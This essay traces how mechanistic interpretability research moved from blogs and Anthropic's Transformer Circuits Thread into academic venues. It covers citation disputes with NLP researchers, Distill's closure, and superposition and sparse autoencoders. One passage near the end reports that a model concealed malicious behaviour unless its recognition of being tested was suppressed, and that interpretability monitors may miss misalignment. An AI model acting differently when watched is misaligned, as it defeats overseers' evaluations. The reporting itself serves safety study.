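# Blog-first publication and missing citations in safety-oriented interpretability research

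## Two research communities and where each publishes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which changes the numbers by arithmetic. Training sets the coefficients of that arithmetic, called weights. The list of numbers that a layer or smaller component produces for a particular input is its activation. Anyone with the model on their own computer can print every weight and activation, but they would learn very little from the printout, because it can contain billions of unlabeled numbers.

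Interpretability research tries to supply the labels. For example, a good model continues the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. A simple test of the model's outputs can confirm this, but an interpretability researcher wants to know where the network represents the subject as plural and which later computations depend on that. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to tell singular from plural subjects using only the model's activations on many sentences of each kind. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in some form. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

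Two groups of researchers study the interpretability of language models. One belongs to academic natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science concerned with human language) and publishes mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability (MI), and its members took it up largely out of concern about the safety of advanced AI. For several years the MI group put most of its results on blogs, forums and company websites. Academic researchers have since complained that some of those results repeat findings from earlier peer-reviewed papers without citing them. The complaint is fairer in some cases than in others, and each case is hard to judge without knowing who the two groups are and what each publication channel requires of authors.

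### The academic community

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a detailed history of both groups from the NLP side. It appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, the NLP community's own interpretability workshop, and the critics of MI it quotes include Yonatan Belinkov, one of the volume's editors. Saphra and Wiegreffe also thank two leading MI researchers, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, for discussion and feedback. The works they discuss include no similarly detailed history from the MI side. Some of their judgements, though not their dates, deserve the caution one would give any participant's account.

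They classify a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or AI-alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if those authors have close ties to the ACL community. This is sensible for a history of who talked to whom, but it means that two papers with the same method can be classified differently.

According to Belinkov and Glass (2018), NLP researchers were publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, mostly on recurrent networks, the type that came before today's transformers. The literature grew quickly, and by December 2018 there was enough for Belinkov and Glass to survey in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. They pointed out that the work had roots in research from before the deep-learning revival.

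The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in 2018, alongside a large NLP conference. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. Their summary of the papers suggests that the study of model internals did not begin with the safety community. The best paper prize went to an academic team, Giulianelli and colleagues, who used probes to find where a language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. They then adjusted the model's hidden states in the direction that would make the probe more likely to be right, and the model's own predictions improved.

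At the same workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that probes trained on networks with random, untrained weights still labelled parts of speech quite accurately. They attributed this to the random states preserving the identity of nearby words, from which the probe could learn the labels by itself. Alishahi and colleagues concluded that a successful probe does not automatically prove that the model has learned any syntax. Later NLP papers introduced better controls, and the same worry about reading too much into a successful decoding returned when MI researchers began to use probes.

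ACL officially recognized interpretability in 2020, when it added a track for the subject, one of four new tracks at its main conference (ACL, 2020). A track is a subject area with its own pool of reviewers, so a paper submitted to one is more likely to reach people who know the topic. The interpretability track accepted 29 of 95 submissions, or 30.5%, compared with 22.7% for the conference as a whole (ACL, 2020). Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many interpretability researchers had struggled to find an audience before the track existed.

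### The mechanistic community

MI began in computer vision. Olah coined the term and first used it in public in March 2020, in a series of articles on image-recognition networks in the online journal Distill. At the time, interpretability in image recognition usually meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a network's output. Several papers had questioned whether these maps were reliable. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish his own project, which was to work out from the weights what individual neurons compute and how they combine into what he called circuits.

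So he was not distinguishing his work from NLP interpretability, and quite possibly few people around him had it in mind. Machine learning in those years largely meant computer vision. Saphra found that in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers referred to CVPR, the main vision conference, as to any ACL conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the MI programme crucial and novel within vision.

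The trouble started when MI researchers turned to language models. Researchers from the Distill project went to the AI company Anthropic, and in December 2021 they started the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the company's own site about the transformer networks behind modern language models. Others followed because the exciting models were language models. But there was already about five years of interpretability literature on language models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's main criticism is that the newcomers didn't engage with it. In their view, MI's goals and methods, once applied to language, directly continued the existing field.

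Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that that judgement has to allow for real additions. In 2022 the Anthropic group described induction heads. NLP researchers had already characterised many single attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. The Anthropic group explained how heads work in pairs. Given the sequence "ABABA", one head marks each position with the token that came before it, which lets a second head find the places that followed an earlier "A" and predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe say this went beyond the earlier work on individual heads and report that the discoveries excited NLP researchers too.

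On this account, the newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They joined because of arguments that advanced language models might threaten human survival and that understanding how the models work internally could reduce the danger. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has been a main way into the community. Someone who enters through MATS has no supervisor who reviews for ACL, and may never have heard of BlackboxNLP. The word "mechanistic" has since acquired at least four meanings, one of which refers simply to membership of this community.

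The two communities now overlap a good deal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from institutions including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the non-profit Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. The cases that caused the most resentment date from earlier years.

### What each channel asks of an author

In computer science, peer-reviewed conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. To publish at an ACL conference, authors submit an anonymous paper to ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Peer review process participants*, each submission gets at least three reviews, and reviewers and authors do not learn each other's names. A more senior reviewer summarizes the reviews. The authors can then submit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose chairs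 decide whether to accept it, or revise it for another round of review.

ACL's *Main Conference* page for 2026 lists a submission deadline of 5 January, reviews on 10 March, decisions on 4 April and the main conference from 5 to 7 July. Even a paper accepted without extra rounds of revision is therefore presented six months after submission, with the decision coming at three months. Each extra round adds months. Accepted papers get one additional page for responding to reviewers' comments, and the text is not meant to change after the final-copy deadline in April.

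A workshop is a smaller, more relaxed meeting, usually a day or two attached to a big conference. BlackboxNLP's 2020 call for papers offered two routes. Full papers went into the proceedings and the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive. Authors could instead send a two-page extended abstract on unfinished work or work that had already appeared outside NLP. The organisers selected these abstracts without double-blind review, put them on the workshop's website and let authors publish the full work elsewhere. For a forum writer who had a promising result but didn't want to spend half a year on it, this would have been a quick way to meet people who knew the earlier literature.

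A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, usually on the archive arXiv, without waiting for peer review. They can post it about as soon as they finish it and replace it with a newer version when they find mistakes. Most academics in machine learning now post a preprint and also submit the paper to a conference or journal. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, posted a preprint in January 2025 and date the version in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research to September, eight months later.

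LessWrong is a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, and the Alignment Forum is a related site for research on making AI systems safe. Authors can publish there the day they finish the work and edit the post afterwards. There are no referees, so any checking is done by readers in the comments. This checking can be quick. In one exchange about whether Anthropic aims to make AI systems more capable, under a 2023 forum post on whether to publish interpretability work, a reader called another commenter's claim false and cited a remark by Olah as proof. When told that the remark didn't support this, the reader conceded that they had read too fast. But commenters choose what to read, don't have to check a method against the literature, and tend to come from the author's own community. If that community doesn't read ACL papers, commenters are unlikely to notice that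 a reference to one is missing.

A laboratory that publishes on its company site decides what appears, when it appears, and who outside the team sees a draft. The articles can be long and polished, with interactive graphics that no conference template would allow, and the company can correct them at any time. An outside researcher who spots a missing citation has little recourse beyond writing to the authors or complaining in public.

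The channels also differ in how they settle who was first. ACL has written rules for its conferences and journal. In principle, authors must cite all relevant prior work, in whatever form it appeared, and credit whatever influenced them. But refereed publications take priority over preprints. ACL expects authors to know every relevant refereed paper, but may excuse them for missing unpublished work, especially if it is recent or little cited. Reviewers should point out a missing preprint but not hold the omission against the paper. ACL treats work that appeared less than three months before the deadline as contemporaneous, so authors need not run detailed comparisons with it, though they should still cite it where they can.

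ACL uses "preprint" broadly to mean any non-refereed paper posted online, so an article on a company site would count as one. It is less clear whether an informal forum post is a "paper" at all. Under the rules, an academic who overlooks either one has a good excuse. A forum author who overlooks an ACL paper breaks no rule, because ACL's policy binds only people who submit to ACL, and the only sanction is a complaint from someone who happens to notice. Priority on the forums depends on the post's date and on readers remembering it. It may count for very little outside the forums, and forum authors knew this.

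### Why forum authors stayed on the forums

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), writing from inside the safety community, listed the publishing options in order of increasing effort and readership: a private document sent to a few trusted people, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, an arXiv paper, and a conference paper. They wrote that academia does not usually count a blog post as research, whatever its quality, and that anyone who wants academic recognition has to publish at least on arXiv.

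Hobbhahn and Chan mention the effort of formal publication, but they don't argue directly from speed. That argument has to be inferred from the calendars above, which show that a post reaches its readers the same day and a conference paper about six months after submission. In a young field with a new result every few weeks, that delay alone would keep many people publishing in less formal venues. Hobbhahn and Chan also list citations, which an academic career requires, among the more personal benefits of publishing widely, but many people in this community were not pursuing an academic career.

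In their post, Hobbhahn and Chan cite feedback as a reason to publish at all. Someone who expects readers takes more care to explain the work and make it robust, and other researchers can then respond with corrections and new directions. They think the forum probably has the highest share of alignment-minded readers of any public venue, which gives it an advantage for safety researchers seeking feedback. They also think that most of a project's direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar topics. If that is right, an author loses little by addressing only that group. This depends on the group already including the people who know the relevant earlier work, which the NLP researchers later disputed.

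Another worry is that publication speeds up AI development. In this community "capabilities" means what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safe they are, and a finding about how networks work might help someone build a stronger one. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways this could happen. The research might directly yield a better design, inspire one, or produce tools that let engineers test their changes faster. They admitted that their evidence was thin. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they cited two recent papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's induction-heads work had been a core motivation. The paper on H3, a new language-model architecture, seems to have set off the discussion. A commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study*, another LessWrong post, recalled that alarm about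 H3 on Twitter had led to the conversation with Hobbhahn from which the post grew.

They expected the risk to grow as the research succeeded, because a tool good enough to make models safe would probably also be good enough to improve them. They advised sharing findings with high potential to advance capabilities among trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They considered probing and the discovery of another circuit harmless.

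Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this post as an example of alignment researchers advocating against publication. That somewhat overstates what Hobbhahn and Chan wrote. They called publication robustly positive so long as it does not help capabilities more than alignment, and they described MI as especially suited to academic venues because it is less speculative than other safety work and overlaps with established academic fields. Saphra and Wiegreffe's description better fits some of the researchers quoted in the post or commenting on it. Nate Soares, one of several researchers whose opinions the post collects, ideally wanted a large interpretability community that shares its research internally but not with outsiders. In the comments, James Payor thought that people overestimate the benefits of publishing. He admired Anthropic's transformer-circuits work but counted it among the research that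 had probably been harmful to release.

Others disagreed. Nanda was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis", wanted significant effort from academia, and thought newcomers worried far too much about the danger. One commenter suspected that interpretability researchers submit too little to conferences and perhaps post too much on blogs. Another, who had students at the University of Melbourne, wanted the community to recruit academics aggressively.

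Convenience probably did more than worry about capabilities to keep most MI results out of conferences. An engineer at any AI company can read LessWrong, so someone who truly feared the misuse of a finding would have kept it in a private document. The worry does help to explain why an author who had already posted would see no reason to do months of further work to reach a larger and less sympathetic audience.

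### The cost on the academic side

Saphra and Wiegreffe date the end of this period to mid-2023. Until then, they write, most MI research circulated on blogs, forums, Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and it rarely reached arXiv or an academic venue. They offer no count, so "most" and "rarely" rest on their knowledge of the field. Exceptions include Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition, which they cite as an arXiv paper. In the slides for their talk, they say the first self-described MI paper at a conference appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

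Many NLP researchers therefore did not know that this community existed. Literature searches do not turn up Slack channels, and forum posts do not appear in conference tracks where specialists would notice them. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that MI researchers may have noticed the absence of NLP researchers from their discussions and mistaken it for a lack of interest. The gap persisted among newcomers because popular MI tutorials often begin their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022, after most of the NLP work on probes, attention and individual neurons had appeared.

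Ignorance of this sort is a decent defence for an NLP researcher who failed to cite a forum post, but a weaker one for an MI researcher who failed to cite an NLP paper. Papers from BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences were free to read in the ACL Anthology the whole time, so an MI researcher could have checked whether someone had already tried a method.

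## Distill and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability team has published the *Transformer Circuits Thread* since December 2021, long enough for its habits of checking, labelling and crediting work to be compared with a journal's. The comparison is natural because the Thread descends from the journal *Distill*, which Chris Olah helped to found and later to suspend. He and his fellow editors explained at length why they no longer believed in the journal model.

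### Distill as a journal

Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set up Distill in March 2017, according to its Wikipedia entry, *Distill (journal)*. Olah and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, were the founding editors. In Y Combinator's launch announcement, *Distill*, the journal's backers promised original research as well as tutorials. The articles were web pages whose figures could let readers change a parameter and see the result, whereas a printed chart shows the result at one setting.

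Distill's founders believed that good explanations and visualizations went unrewarded because universities and employers didn't see them as real publications, and that a proper journal would fix this. The journal stayed small, with 12 papers in its first year or so, which its editors attributed to a small pool of possible authors and editors (Distill, 2018). Distill counted more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. Critics at the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen complained that most of the authors worked for Google.

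Formally, Distill had peer review, and an editor accepted or rejected each submission. But the editors, all volunteers, also coached the authors, and on some early articles they spent more than 50 hours on diagrams, prose and structure. It is hard to reject an article after putting that much work into it. Some authors offered these editors co-authorship, which would have disqualified them from judging the article. Editors also wrote a fair share of the articles. Another editor handled those at arm's length, but people still accused the journal of promoting its own staff, and the team held back several articles by editors despite thinking them worth reading.

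Like most journals, Distill gave each accepted article a volume number, an issue number and a DOI, the permanent identifier that libraries use. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* explains that the Internet Archive keeps copies and that any institution may make its own. Readers could report mistakes publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### Why the editors stopped

Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the notice that appeared in Distill (2021) on 2 July, announcing a one-year pause that might become indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out, which the editors blamed on conflicting goals. They wanted to mentor people they might have to reject, and to write for a venue that was supposed to be independent of them. They had also lost faith in the theory behind founding the journal. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good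 article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name would not sway conservative ones. They believed the effort required was holding back more Distill-style work.

Distill's editors recommended self-publication for most papers because it is fast, allows any format, and doesn't require an article to fit a journal's scope. Their argument about incentives deserves the most attention. In journal review, authors have the most at stake and the least control, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. Authors who instead ask colleagues for comments organize the process quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on helping someone they know.

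The editors granted that journal review can catch errors, filter out weak papers, give junior researchers feedback and, when it is double-blind, make publishing fairer. It can also push groups at different institutions who study similar topics to engage with each other's criticism. The editors then gave reasons to doubt that journals are the best way to catch errors, help junior researchers or promote fairness. They did not return to engagement between institutions, and a citation gap is a failure of that engagement.

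The editors' praise for informal review has the same weakness, because colleagues who know the author tend to have read the same papers. The editors pointed out that thousands of papers have an audience of only a handful of researchers, the same ones a journal would ask to review. That may well be right for a settled subfield, but informal review works badly for a group that moves into a new field and does not yet know who those researchers are. The MI researchers were in that position when they turned from images to language a few months later.

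### How the Thread works

The Thread opened five months after Distill's pause. Its founders wrote that they would previously have submitted to Distill, and that they were now following David Ha, a researcher who builds a website for each project. Distill's editors had recommended Ha's approach partly because a standalone site is neutral ground for authors from several institutions. The Thread is not neutral in this way because it belongs to a team at one company, Anthropic, although Anthropic left room for collaborations with other institutions.

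The team tells readers how seriously to take each item. The Thread's index labels the two main early articles "paper" and the exercises and tool descriptions "note". *Transformer Circuit Videos*, a page of recorded talks from the same period, opens with a warning that the thinking is very rough and may well contain errors. Since May 2023 the team has also published regular collections of small findings. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat these findings like a few minutes of a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some will grow into papers, and others the team is unlikely ever to write up. The feed relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* shows that the team was still publishing the collections in June 2026.

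These labels are honest and useful, but they don't settle who has priority. Unlike remarks at a lab meeting, the updates stay online with a date. If an academic publishes a full paper on something the team mentioned in an update a year earlier, it's unclear whether the academic has missed a prior result or only some informal thoughts.

Corrections mostly take the form of newer work. According to the videos page, a paper has superseded the first few videos. The 2022 article on induction heads gives a stricter definition than the previous article, which it describes as "a bit vague on the exact definition". Science normally proceeds this way, and conference papers are treated no better once published, but someone who reads only the older article won't learn from it that the definition has changed.

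Outside groups sometimes repeat the work. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire rebuilt the method of a 2025 Thread article that traces which internal features lead to a given output. The method needs a substitute network that imitates parts of the original model, and Goodfire's version performed about as well as Anthropic had reported. Replications like this help check published results, but they happen after publication and only if somebody finds the time.

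### An early article: induction heads, 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of attention heads that complete a repeated pattern in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The article has 26 authors, all listed under Anthropic, including the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It came out on 8 March 2022 and is roughly 16,000 words long.

Language models predict the later words of a text better than the early ones because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the difference between a model's error at the 50th token (a word or piece of a word) and at the 500th. They followed 34 models through training and found that most of this ability develops abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads form in the same period. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads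 formed at a different point in training, the jump in in-context learning shifted too. They also switched off individual heads, more than 50,000 times, to measure what each contributed.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. It calls its evidence preliminary and indirect. Its tables rate the evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models. The paper was also meant to establish a norm of reporting indirect evidence even when it isn't conclusive.

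A conference reviewer might well have asked for "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" to finish its argument or reduce its claim. On the Thread, the paper could be published with the large claim intact and tables grading the evidence, including its weaknesses. A reader who studies those tables will learn more about the weaknesses than most conference papers would reveal. However, the authors assigned the grades themselves. They also wrote the statement in the Thread's index that the article reports a "previously unknown phase change", and no referee had to approve that claim of novelty.

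Olsson and colleagues include a related work section in the article and credit the core of their method for comparing models during training to earlier work by Erhan and colleagues. Anthropic trained the 34 models itself, so an outsider who wanted to examine the same kind of head had to find or train other models first. The article went on arXiv in September 2022, six months after the website version, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have followed. It still entered the academic literature. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, which other researchers published at the conference ICML in 2024, starts from the "robust evidence" for these heads and examines how they form.

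### A recent article: the global workspace, July 2026

The Thread's procedures had grown a good deal by the time it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). With its appendices, the article runs to close to 50,000 words and has more than 90 figures.

Its 16 authors introduce a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation inclines the model to say, now or later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for the activation at the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The tool depends on the average

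$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

taken over positions and over a thousand sample texts. This is a matrix that describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ typically carries through to the end of the network. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then applying the model's own final step for choosing words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

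When Claude, Anthropic's model, works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model writes only 49. When the researchers replaced the internal 42 with 63, the answer 70 became much more likely. They conclude that the model keeps a small set of representations that it can report and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. They compare this to global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialized systems at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

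The related work section is long and specific. Gurnee and colleagues trace the lens to two earlier tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, and the idea of averaging to Hernandez and colleagues. They report that Li and colleagues had already read an unspoken intermediate step from a model's middle layers and altered it to change the answer, which closely resembles one of Gurnee and colleagues' main experiments. A reader unfamiliar with the field can tell from this section which parts of the work are new.

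Three people helped review the paper, including at least two members of Anthropic's own team. The authors also thank 23 others, mostly philosophers or scientists of consciousness, for comments on drafts. Some of them later wrote responses at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic published as a collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

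Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the modern form of the theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, the project's supervisor, in May and June 2026. In their draft commentary, they objected that the article had not shown all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which their theory requires, and that 25 concepts at once was far more than the three or four that people can hold in mind. Anthropic's team responded with new analyses, which conference reviewers hope for but often don't get. With ambiguous input, the model's later layers settled quickly on a single reading, and the 25 concepts turned out to be facets of about six ideas. Dehaene and Naccache added these results to their commentary in italics, so anyone can see what changed and why.

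The other commentators were less convinced by the comparison with the brain. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, wrote that the case for a global workspace was not conclusive. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called the paper fantastic but declined to judge whether the analogy holds. He and two junior researchers had used an advance draft to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. The tests on several languages and on misspelled words worked, but those on arithmetic and on planning a rhyme did not. Nanda thought his team's mistakes or a weaker model could plausibly explain the failures.

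This is more scrutiny than many conference papers get, and it was ready when the article appeared on 6 July. Distill's editors had suspected that review would work better if it focused on important or controversial papers and counted as a contribution in its own right, and this comes close to that. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. They were also not entirely disinterested. Dehaene and Naccache were assessing apparent support for their own theory, which they called a landmark. Nanda co-authored the 2022 induction heads article while at Anthropic, although he now works for a competitor, which makes his praise more persuasive than a colleague's would be.

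Gurnee and colleagues released their code and test prompts, and an outside developer built an online demo that runs on open models. Their main results, however, are about versions of Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Their suggested citation lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal and gives a web address but no DOI. It would be unfair to fault them for not having a peer-reviewed version as of October 2026, since conference publication takes about six months from submission.

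### Olah's principles on credit

Olah wrote about credit well before the Thread existed. In *Collaboration & Credit Principles* (2019), he described trust between researchers as a shared resource that quarrels over attribution can easily damage. He especially advised researchers to be generous, to publish a statement of what each author contributed, and to mark a draft "author order not finalized" until the order is settled.

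The Thread fully follows the second of these. The 2022 article marks its core contributors and includes a contributions statement. The 2026 article records who conceived the Jacobian lens, who first implemented it, who ran which early experiments and who prepared the code for release. This detail benefits a junior researcher on a 26-author paper, and academic papers in the same field often give much less of it.

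But contribution statements and notes on author order only settle credit among a paper's own authors. Of Olah's three main points, only generosity extends to a stranger whose paper came first. Generosity is harder to check than the presence of a contribution statement, because an author may be sincerely generous to everyone they have heard of and still omit earlier work they don't know about. The 2026 article meets even the standard of generosity well. It appeared after years of complaints about missing citations, and by then the team knew the literature on language models far better than newcomers did in 2021.

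### What the format gains and loses

The best evidence for the format is Nanda's replication. He found the appendices on method very helpful for rebuilding the lens and testing whether his version worked. A coding agent given the paper did most of the work. Gurnee and colleagues had also tested how many sample texts the tool needs and found that ten do nearly as well as a thousand, so Nanda could use only 25. A conference paper might have had room for the formula and a few results, but probably not for all the tests he used to decide where he could cut back. The interactive figures also help, because readers can inspect every layer at every word instead of relying on an example that the authors picked.

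The released code lets outsiders check the method far better than the main findings. Nanda had found the arithmetic results on Claude especially persuasive, but they were among the results he could not reproduce on Qwen. Perhaps Qwen calculates differently, his test was poor, or the effect is less robust than the article suggests. The obvious next step would be to run his version of the test on Claude, but only Anthropic can do that. Conference publication would not have solved this, because conferences also accept papers on closed models.

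Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the article's findings. A product with something like conscious access attracts attention, and a tool that reads its hidden reasoning supports the company's claim to take safety seriously. On the day the article appeared, Anthropic also published a post for the general public, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which begins with what goes on in the reader's own brain. Yet the article does not read like advertising. It reports that suppressing Claude's internal recognition that a scenario was a test could bring out malicious behaviour it had otherwise concealed. It does not claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough to catch a misaligned model. In one test of automated auditing, an auditor that used the article's lens scored 4.5, while another method scored 10. No referee required Anthropic to include these results,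 and a company that cared only about its image would have cut them.

Good faith of this kind doesn't help with work that the authors have never come across. In 2026 the team knew that consciousness researchers would object to its claims about consciousness, so it sent them drafts. Authors can't do this if they don't know who is likely to object. A conference chair assigns reviewers whom the authors haven't picked, and sometimes one of them has written a paper that the authors forgot to cite.

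## Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Many neurons in a trained network respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are hard to interpret because they have no single clear meaning.

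Chris Olah and his co-authors had noticed neurons like this in image-recognition networks by 2017. In 2020 they suggested that such neurons arise because the network stores more features than it has neurons, which they called superposition. Anthropic's team demonstrated the effect in toy networks in 2022, and in 2023 it used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a language model. Nearly every part of this work has an academic precedent, and because most of it is mathematics, readers can check fairly exactly which parts are old.

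### Three features in two dimensions

A feature here is some property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is Korean". Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to carry three features. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, and write the arrows as the columns of a matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

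If $x$ lists the three feature values, the layer holds the two numbers $h=Wx$. To read the features back, the model multiplies $h$ by the transpose of $W$, which measures how far $h$ points along each arrow. It then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result is $x'=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx)$.

With only the first feature active, $x=(1,0,0)$ and $W^TWx=(1,-0.5,-0.5)$. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is $(1,0,0)$, which matches the input. With the first two features active, $W^TWx=(0.5,0.5,-1)$ and the output is $(0.5,0.5,0)$, which has the correct features at half strength. With all three active, the arrows cancel, so $h$ and the output are both zero.

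Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, and we measure squared error. A network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third has an error of 1 whenever the third is on, or $p$ on average. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. At $p=0.05$, the triangle's average error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for ignoring the third feature. At $p=0.5$, it is 0.56, compared with 0.5. So superposition gives lower error when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

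I chose the arrows in the example by hand, whereas in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used training to set them.

Their network computes $x'=\text{ReLU}(W^TWx+b)$, where $b$ is an adjustable offset, and training minimizes the squared error, weighted by feature importance. When every feature is active all the time, the network keeps as many features as it has dimensions and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, it keeps more features than it has dimensions. Without the ReLU, it never keeps these extra features, because the stray −0.5s would stay in the output.

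Elhage and colleagues also studied how the change happens by training networks with two features and a single dimension, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. The network could ignore one feature or store the two as opposites, $W=(1,-1)$. The best solution switched abruptly between arrangements, which they called a phase change.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the arrows formed regular shapes. To find these shapes, Elhage and colleagues defined the share of a dimension that feature $i$ occupies:

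$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the feature's arrow and $\hat W_i$ is the same arrow scaled to length 1. Each arrow of the triangle has the value $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$. The trained networks' values clustered at ⅔ and at a few other fractions, such as ½ for pairs of opposite arrows and ⅖ for pentagons.

They suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to the toy model. Outside researchers who repeated the experiments confirmed the basic results but changed some details. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the offset, and found another arrangement, in which both arrows point the same way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the map of phases looks quite different with other activation functions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reported that arrow lengths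 in toy networks with 1,000 features stay close to either 0 or 1 across many settings, so the all-or-nothing result seems to hold more generally than any particular map.

### Finding the arrows

In a real language model nobody knows the arrows, or even how many there are. Researchers see only the activations $h$ and have to work out a dictionary of directions $d_i$ such that each activation is a sum of a few of them:

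$$h\approx \hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes the coefficients with one layer, $f_i(h)=\text{ReLU}(W_e(h-b)+b_e)_i$, where $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned. Training adjusts the coefficients and directions together to minimize

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(h)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

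The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three arrows add up to zero, so the activation $(1,0)$ equals both $d_1$ and $1.1d_1+0.1d_2+0.1d_3$. Both have zero reconstruction error, but the first has a lower total loss because its penalty is $\lambda$ instead of $1.3\lambda$, and it uses one feature instead of three.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried this on artificial data soon after the toy-model article appeared, and recovered the features it had put in. Its first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Bricken and colleagues then trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in the layer they studied. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one with 4,096 in detail.

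Bricken and colleagues had first tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms. They preferred the SAE partly because it scales easily to large datasets. They also worried that the classic methods might be too strong. In the triangle example with two features active, the ReLU readout returned both at half strength. An algorithm that is given the arrows and searches for the smallest non-negative coefficients that reproduce $h$ will return $(1,1,0)$, at full strength. In a real network, such an algorithm could find features that the network's own layers cannot read. An SAE's encoder resembles one of those layers, so they expected it to have similar limits.

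### The older versions

In 1989, Simon Thorpe wrote about distributed coding, in which many neurons together represent one thing. To represent sixteen objects made from four shapes and four colours, a brain could use sixteen neurons, one per object, or eight, one for each shape and each colour. It could also number the objects in binary and use only four neurons. Anthropic borrowed Thorpe's coloured shapes for an informal note on distributed representations, which disclaimed any novelty and asked readers to send references.

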